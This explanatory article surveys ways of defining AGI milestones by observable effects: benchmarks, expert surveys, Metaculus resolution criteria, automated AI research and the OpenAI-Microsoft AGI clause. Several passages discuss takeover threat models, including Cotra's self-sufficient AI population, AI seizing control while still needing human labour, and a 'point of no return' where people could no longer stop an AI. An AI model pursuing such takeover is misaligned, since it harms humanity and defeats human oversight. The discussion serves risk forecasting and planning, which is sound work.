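# Defining AGI milestones by their measurable effects, and tracking progress towards them

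## Why forecasters look for effects instead of a definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person can. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both trying to build it, and governments, investors and researchers want to know when it might arrive. Forecasters try to predict the dates of milestones, which are described events or states of affairs. AGI makes a poor milestone because two people who give different dates for it may be predicting different events. Many forecasters therefore predict something an outsider could observe, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, how much paid work it takes over, or how much it speeds up AI research.

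The term AGI was in use before it became a forecasting target. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a little-noticed 1997 paper on military technology. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it as a book title in the early 2000s. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the name out of frustration with single-purpose systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. A vague term was good enough for that contrast. She says the usual definitions later dropped physical tasks, once it was clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects.

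### Three definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Checking whether a system meets this definition would require a list of valuable work, evidence that the system beats people at most of it, and evidence that it does so largely without a person's help or correction. The charter doesn't include such a list or specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly needed a firmer definition for their contract and settled on systems that can reach $100 billion in profits, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, which cites reporting by The Information. An accountant could check that figure, but it may have little to do with general intelligence, since, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out, the iPhone has also earned billions.

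Hendrycks and colleagues leave the economy out of their definition of AGI. They count an AI as AGI once it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory, hearing and speed, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. An AI reaches AGI at 100%, so an observer would have to see it pass the tests in every domain. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories.

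Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score has limits. Equal weights are one choice among many, and a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also say that the score does not directly predict automation, so a forecaster who wants to know about jobs needs other evidence.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines a series of levels instead of a single threshold. It grades systems by how well they perform and across how many kinds of task. The levels above "No AI" are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional and Superhuman. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, such as literate, fluent adults for English writing.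 The system doesn't have to do physical work or be deployed, because a demonstration of its abilities is enough. The paper grades autonomy on a separate scale.

To place a system on this ladder, an observer would need an agreed set of tasks and a sample of skilled adults who had done them. The 2023 paper provides neither. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how useful each family of definitions would be for judging a claim of AGI, adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concedes that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

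The definitions also require different levels of capability. Morris and colleagues judge that many older definitions correspond to their Competent level, but they put OpenAI's at Exceptional, two levels higher. They also criticize the OpenAI charter's reference to economic value because it seems to imply deployment, and law or custom may keep a capable system out of use for years.

### One system, several verdicts

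On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced the model GPT-6 Astra by saying "welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed with "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. When a journalist asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied, according to Huxiu, that AGI no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. By then, a fixed term had replaced the AGI trigger in that agreement.

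The evidence on Astra comes largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) collects several of Astra's scores. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks.

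People can accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether AGI has been reached. Someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter would say no, or at least not yet, based on the office tasks. Someone who uses the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues would also ask about memory, which the mathematics and office scores don't measure. The percentages are of little help in placing a system on DeepMind's scale, because getting 59.3% of tasks correct doesn't show what share of skilled adults would have done worse. Someone who thinks of AGI mainly as the ability to reason through hard problems may think the FrontierMath results already settled the question.

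Even a single benchmark can produce two very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the benchmark's makers, ARC Prize, use for all models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 treats the lower score as closer to the ability of the model alone, and the higher one as the ability of a whole, specially tuned system. Forecasters usually care about capability, meaning what an AI system can do when set up well, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The higher score is the better measure of capability in this sense, though it measures the model and adapter together. ARC Prize said that it did not claim Astra was AGI.

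A score of 99.9% also leaves a better model almost no room to score higher. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen while those systems still fail at ordinary office work.

The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that this unevenness is why the term no longer works. AI is far ahead in some areas and behind in others, so it may meet different definitions of AGI years apart. If it had improved smoothly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, one system might have met them all at about the same time. She compares AGI to a cloud, which is useful to point at from far away but not much help from inside, where she thinks today's systems are. She advises people who expect AI to change the world abruptly to name the particular milestone they think will cause the change, such as fully automated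 AI research.

### Existing, being used, changing society

A definition that everyone accepted would still leave open which event a forecast was about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, separate three of them. First a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people build it into widely used products or ways of working. Finally it starts to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states. (Language models drafted most of the text of this review, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

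The gaps between these events can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps further by helping with its own deployment. The length of the gaps is therefore a separate forecasting question.

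A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because the first is usually predicting when AGI will exist and the second when it will have transformative effects. The two predictions are also useful to different people. Anyone guarding against a dangerous capability has to act when it first exists, because it can do harm before it is widely used. A labour ministry has more time and can watch the job market. "Transformative AI", meaning AI whose effects rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, is defined by the last of the three events.

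### What wording does to a date

The best-known evidence on wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

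Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates people quote as the survey's medians are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
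| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation (2116) is hard to defend. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

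Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. This may have made full automation seem harder. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations". Others may have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

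That last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues, who otherwise carefully distinguish capability from deployment, describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, but respondents were told it did not. Anyone who relies on that description will read the 69 years as a forecast of how slowly the economy adopts AI, when much of the gap may come from the phrasing.

The dates also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends also merging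 the tasks and occupations questions. That would give a single date that is easier to quote, but it would hide how much the wording matters.

These figures are now dated. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but by September 2026 Huxiu was listing computer-checkable proofs among GPT-6 Astra's achievements. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon, and in early 2026 RAND's review still treated the 2023 wave as the latest large survey of experts. In a smaller poll, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They were volunteers whom Epoch AI loosely describes as junior AI professionals, so the difference from 2047 may reflect who was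 asked as well as when. A standing panel avoids some of this problem by asking the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel whose eighth round was the first to repeat a question from its first round, in summer 2025.

### Disagreement that remains

A better definition of AGI will not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues find that even people who share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. One of their examples is a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. This milestone is very clearly defined, yet a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining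 disputes over AGI to questions of fact, such as whether current methods can reach AGI and how quickly an economy adopts what they produce.

Disputes about observable effects can be settled, because a forecast of one can turn out wrong on a particular day. Arguing over whether Astra "is" AGI will not produce forecasts like that. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes anyone can check, so nobody knows whose judgement to trust. They suggest two effects that would force planners to drop the assumptions behind long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

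## Choosing which effect to forecast

A forecaster who stops using "AGI" as a milestone still has to pick an effect to forecast, and the candidates may arrive decades apart. The choice matters more as the forecast dates get nearer. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast just by changing the definition.

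Five kinds of milestone come up often. No one person has forecast dates for all five, but separate statements by the people who proposed them suggest a rough order, from AI that beats experts at short tasks to AI that could carry on without people.

### Beating experts against the clock

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single AGI threshold with a scale. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can do problem sets, write short articles and handle most of the separate tasks in an office job, and a one-month AGI could found a startup or write an operating system. Ngo expected a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts. He also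 defined a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. By superintelligence he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

An observer would need to see time-limited contests between AI and experts on a broad sample of tasks. Because the scale measures progress long before AI reaches the end point, it would suit someone who faces the same decision repeatedly, such as a manager who reviews every few months which assignments to give to AI.

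The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is hard to apply to an AI with uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does far better at advanced mathematics than at office procedures. An AI like that might beat experts on problems that take them weeks but lose to them on half-hour chores, so no single value of t would describe it well.

### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on work inside the companies that build AI. The first milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The milestone is reached when the company would get as much done with the AI and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI, using no more than 5% of its computing power to run the AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this more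 simply as the point when the company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

This is less demanding than the group's earlier "superhuman coder", which, in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, had to do the work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Comparisons of the group's older and newer dates have to allow for this change.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can code and matches the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. At that point the company no longer needs human researchers.

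Cotra has a similar milestone for research as a whole. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits that 25% is arbitrary, and places it on a longer scale with three named points:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress with no people at all, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people.
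- **Supremacy:** the work would go faster without people, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing.

On this scale, the Automated Coder is parity for coding. Cotra's 25% threshold lies somewhat beyond parity for research.

These milestones matter most to people who have to decide how fast AI companies may go and what safeguards they need first, because AI that does its own research might improve very quickly. The milestones are hard to observe directly, since no company will remove its human researchers to test whether AI can replace them. Cotra thinks people could miss adequacy in particular, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

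### Replacing remote jobs

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil forecast when 99% of "currently fully remote jobs" would be automatable. Restricting the milestone to remote jobs means the forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics. The word "currently" fixes the list of jobs, so work invented or reshaped later doesn't count. Even with this shared wording, their median forecasts were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

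Other forecasters use different shares. One AI Futures Project milestone is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's model, this means AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation, with a large technology company's resources behind it. It only has to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. Scott Alexander uses a threshold of 90% of knowledge-work jobs in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

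The difference between 90% and 99% could matter a lot if the last few jobs are the hardest. All three versions describe what AI could do, so employment statistics can't show whether any of them has been met. An observer would have to give AI a sample of real jobs and see whether it can do them. Governments and employers could use the result to prepare for job losses before they begin.

### Transformative AI

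Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI when he was explaining why Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he described it as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. A longer definition gives three ways to qualify:

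- AI can do everything human scientists do in developing some technology, and people later credit that technology with such a transition.
- AI can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

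Karnofsky wanted to know whether the milestone had at least a 10% chance of being reached within 20 years. A loose description is good enough for that, because no one had to judge on a particular day whether it had been reached.

Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who came across Open Philanthropy's definition thought of something much smaller, like the often-predicted "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses the term more loosely, for AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Mass surveillance that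 permanently strengthened authoritarian governments might qualify under that wording, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judges that effects of this kind fall far short of an industrial revolution.

Later versions replace the historical comparison with a rate. Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines describes AI that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy would then double about every three years instead of every 23 to 35. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the idea to technology and describes "a century in a decade", which is also a tenfold speed-up. One of the examples in Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) uses a lower threshold, a doubling of the rate of technological progress.

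One advantage of forecasting economic growth is that statistical agencies already publish figures for it. But Toner is wary of this measure because some of the people who have thought hardest about the subject believe AI could transform the world without producing extreme economic figures. She finds physical signs more helpful, such as a civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

### AI that no longer needs people

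Cotra proposed her own alternative to AGI, the self-sufficient AI population, in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and put up buildings to house them. In time they would need new science to get around shortages.

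She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But AI might seize control while it still needed people for some physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026) discusses weaker versions of full AI self-sufficiency that would arrive sooner. Cotra calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects one of the weaker versions to be more relevant to policy. For example, one could forecast how many people a given AI population would still need, and whether they would need any expertise. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, can imagine AI running a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow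 its instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Cotra suggests that thousands of people, along with millions of robots, might be enough to support the AIs. Lee's first guess is tens of millions of people, because there are mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world and somebody has to be near each one.

### What could change the order

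The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder first, then an automated researcher, then AI that can do nearly all remote work. Cotra likewise expects AI to take over AI research before it takes over the production of chips, power and everything else AI runs on. Transformative AI is harder to place in this order. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would probably be under way before people became entirely unnecessary, but Karnofsky deliberately allowed for AI that excels in only a few areas. Such a system could transform one important science while still being unable to do most office jobs.

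The gap between the coder and the researcher could disappear. In a later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster cites preliminary results in which the model Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But the gap could also be long. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists as a common mistake the assumption that AI research is "just hill-climbing", or improving a score step by step. If research also requires judgement that no score captures, success on checkable tasks is weak evidence about the rest of research.

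Automated research might also stall for lack of computing power to run experiments. Companies could then automate remote jobs one at a time, through ordinary product development, without ever building a superhuman researcher. A law that slowed AI research but didn't restrict office software would have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for such a law, because the project now assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible.

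AI could also become self-sufficient before robots have spread through the economy. Cotra thinks highly intelligent systems in a data centre might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and AI could then do without people. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades.

### When AI can do the work but hardly anyone uses it

AI could become able to do most remote work at a competitive price while hardly anyone has adopted it. Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 50% chance that this gap will be shorter than ten years. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, but regulation could slow it down.

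The milestones give different verdicts on this situation.

| Milestone | Reached? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| t-AGI | Yes, up to some t | Only performance counts |
| Automated Coder | Probably | Coding is remote work, and the test covers one company, not the economy |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Unclear | Research taste may be among the things AI still can't do |
| 99% of remote jobs automatable | Only if "most" means 99% | Adoption is irrelevant |
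| Transformative AI, Karnofsky's short definition | Not yet | No transition has begun |
| Transformative AI, tenfold growth if widely used | Perhaps | Someone must estimate growth in a world that doesn't exist |
| Self-sufficient AI population | No | People still run the mines, factories and power plants |

Karnofsky's longer definition doesn't clearly apply either. It includes AI that is merely capable of doing most of the world's jobs, but most of those jobs aren't remote.

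The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman illustrates a further problem with the word "precipitates" in the short definition. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have taken ten years to transform the world, but the AI of 2026 does it in one. The 2026 system precipitates the transition, but the 2025 system was already capable of doing so, and it is unclear whether the 2025 system counts as transformative. He finds it odd that the answer depends on facts about the world as well as on the AI. He would tentatively like a milestone to depend only on the AI's own capabilities.

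Cotra disagrees, at least about self-sufficiency, and calls the dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as soon as they can, or at most a couple of years later. Someone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about how the future will go, and she wants a forecast to reveal that disagreement. Her argument is strongest for the AI industry, which is unusually eager to use its own product, and much weaker for hospitals or courts.

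### Measurable or relevant

An exchange in the comments under Ord's *Broad Timelines* sets out the main trade-off. The essay is about how to plan when nobody knows the date, so Ord chose his threshold with planning in mind. It is roughly the point at which AI could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. Plans that would only produce results after this point are likely to be badly disrupted.

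Ord defends vague terms with his own cloud comparison. Hikers who see a cloud on the mountain above them can sensibly rope themselves together before they reach it, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it. He accepts that the idea of a cloud helps them less once they are inside it.

A commenter used that concession against him. The three examples differ a lot, and each is vague in its own way. People could argue for years about whether AI is able to take over, as they have about AGI, and it is unclear how anyone would tell "permanently unemployable" from unemployed. The commenter wrote that if the aim is to ground the debate in something measurable, these milestones will also become less useful as they get close.

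Ord agreed that his examples are vague and could happen at different times, but he knew of no precise ones that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the date by which work on AI must have had its effect, such as the deadline for solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how its date relates to that deadline. It would also shift forecasters' attention to how hard the last 1% of jobs are to automate, which is the wrong focus. Some of those jobs may stay with people only because the law requires a responsible human or because clients value the relationship.

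Alexander's estimates suggest that the second forecast can be harder. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work arrives by 2027 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2045, a spread of 18 years. He then estimates how much longer it would take to reach the "point of no return", where people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than 3 years and a 75% chance that it takes less than 50, a spread of 47 years. On these estimates, even someone who knew exactly when AI would be able to do the work would be very unsure when the deadline Ord cares about would come.

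The AI Futures Project ran into the same problem. It originally forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder from time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Time horizon is fairly easy to measure, but the group had to guess which value corresponds to an Automated Coder. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one year because a new model had impressed him. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) adds that a single assumption about how the horizon grows could move its forecast from 2028 to 2049.

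The group has since given most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at these companies. Uplift is harder to measure than time horizon, and Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift relies partly on staff surveys and other researchers' judgement. The group still prefers uplift because its members find it much easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would bring than what time horizon it would have.

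Ord is right that a precise milestone needs a second forecast, of what would follow from reaching it. His own threshold also depends on that forecast, but combines it with the first in a single date. A reader who disagrees with the date can't tell whether the dispute is about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow. Separate forecasts would show which, and evidence can correct the first while the second is still uncertain. A single loose date may be enough for someone choosing a career, but it is little help to two people trying to find out why they disagree.

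Toner's advice to name a specific milestone fits this two-step approach, because she attaches a consequence to each milestone. She says AI as adaptable as people could lead to massive, irreversible job losses, while self-sufficient AI would no longer need humans and could therefore dispense with them. Stating both the milestone and its consequence lets other people challenge the milestone's date or the supposed consequence.

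Stein-Perlman starts with what the forecast is for. He argues that a good milestone should track something people care about and be easy to forecast, and that the best choice may be a specific capability that would be a big deal by itself. He objects to "high-level machine intelligence", the all-tasks milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues, because he expects it to arrive after the things that deserve attention. For some decisions, a single date is not enough, and it can be more useful to know which capabilities will come before transformative AI, in what order and how far apart.

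### A procedure for choosing

Forecasters can choose a milestone by starting from the decision the forecast is meant to inform. Suppose a labour ministry is considering a retraining programme that takes three years to set up, and wants it running before AI does half of all knowledge work. The ministry would have to decide at least three years before that point, so figures on jobs already lost would come too late.

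The ministry could watch for AI that can do 90% of knowledge work. Alexander puts a 25% chance on the diffusion gap being shorter than three years, so on his estimates this signal has a 75% chance of giving enough notice. If a 25% risk of being late is too high, the ministry needs an earlier signal, such as AI that can do 50% of the work. But an earlier signal is a less precise guide to when the job losses will come, and the ministry may pay for a programme years before anyone needs it.

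A regulator who needs a year to put safeguards in place before superintelligence may not have enough time if they wait for the Automated Coder. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow that milestone within a year. Waiting for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would come later, would leave even less time. A threshold for coding uplift could give earlier warning. In 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was twofold at the time and would be twentyfold at the Automated Coder, so a regulator who trusted them could act when uplift reached fivefold.

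## Writing a milestone so that people can agree it was reached

A regulator who plans to act when coding uplift reaches fivefold still has to specify the company, the engineers and the source of the figures. Forecasters call such written conditions resolution criteria. A judge uses them to decide whether AI has reached the milestone, and they work if two people who bet on opposite outcomes would accept the same verdict.

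### What the criteria have to settle

Two forecasters who bet on "AI can do remote work by the end of 2028" could agree about everything AI had done by then and still both claim to have won, because the sentence leaves at least ten things open.

| Left open | The argument that follows |
|---|---|
| Which systems count | A company has an unreleased model that can do the work, but no employer can buy it. |
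| Which tasks | AI can do bookkeeping and translation but can't run a project. |
| Compared with whom | AI writes better code than a new graduate and worse code than a senior engineer. |
| Success rate | AI succeeds on 70% of assignments, and one side had assumed 95%. |
| Cost | AI does a $300 job for $3,000. |
| Human help | Someone rewrote the instructions twice and picked the best of ten attempts. |
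| Date | The model existed in December 2028, but its developer announced it in March 2029. |
| Evidence | Only the developer has seen the test results. |
| Judge | Each side proposes an expert who already agrees with it. |
| What happens if the source disappears | The benchmark both sides had in mind closed in 2027. |

Relying on judges has already caused trouble on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on whether "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One trader objected that such experts are biased and asked for a testable definition. In another market, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the creator deleted their account, and the traders had to discuss what should decide the outcome instead. One proposal was to copy a market about passing a high-quality Turing test, in which judges try to tell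 a machine from a person by talking to both. That would have changed the bet for anyone who had a broader idea of AGI in mind.

### Metaculus and the Atari game

Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosts two questions that people often cite as forecasts of AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when someone would publicly announce a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

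- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
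- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system has to be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This rules out four specialist programs packaged together, but it doesn't clearly rule out one language model trained on exactly these four tasks.

The question is unusually clear about what counts as evidence, who judges it and which date applies. Metaculus (2023) accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can meet the conditions. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on the outcome. The date that counts is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the verdict comes later.

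By February 2026, AI had met three of the four conditions, according to the business professor Ethan Mollick. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) gives his list: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 for the SAT. Only the Atari game remained. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet every condition. A newer model could probably do all three, though its developer has little reason to repeat such old tests. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is another obstacle. Data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten, and outsiders can't inspect it.

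Few people would have expected the game to be the last condition left to meet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. Late-2026 models may well be able to learn the game too, since GPT-6 Astra did well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. The question can't be settled until somebody tests one system on the conditions and publishes the result, or a developer states that the system would pass.

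Forecasters seem to have noticed that the wording matters. When the Manifold market on "weak AGI" opened, the Metaculus crowd expected the milestone on October 18, 2025. By late October 2025, the question was still unresolved and the median forecast had moved to October 2027. AI improved a great deal in the meantime, so the wording probably explains much of the delay. One Manifold trader bet against the milestone because of its Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements.

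The Loebner Prize hasn't run since 2019. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The separate weakly general AI question can still be resolved without the contest because it only requires passing a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but whoever judges it now has to decide which tests count.

The other Metaculus question, about "general" AI, is much more demanding. Its criteria, as copied in the Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, start with a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges are told to unmask the machine. The system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from the instructions, and score highly on a broad knowledge benchmark and a set of programming problems. In October 2025 the median forecast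 for the Metaculus question was June 2033, nearly six years after the one for weakly general AI. The model car is the obvious obstacle, since a language model can't assemble one by answering questions, so the date is partly a forecast about robots even when it is quoted as a forecast of AGI.

Even these careful criteria conflict on the success rate. The system has to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. A system that passes half the time is not reliable, but if its developer ran five tests, it would have a 97% chance of passing at least one.

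### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The stakes in the Metaculus questions are mostly points and reputation, but OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to a milestone. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that agreement changed. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter. TechRadar describes the original clause as vague and says that only OpenAI could invoke it, so OpenAI would have decided whether the milestone had been reached even though it stood to gain from the decision.

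The $100 billion threshold came from a 2023 agreement that the companies never published. The Information reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The word "ability" makes the threshold harder to check, because someone has to forecast the profits a system could earn instead of adding up the profits a company has earned. The threshold makes commercial sense, though, because it would let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay those investors in full.

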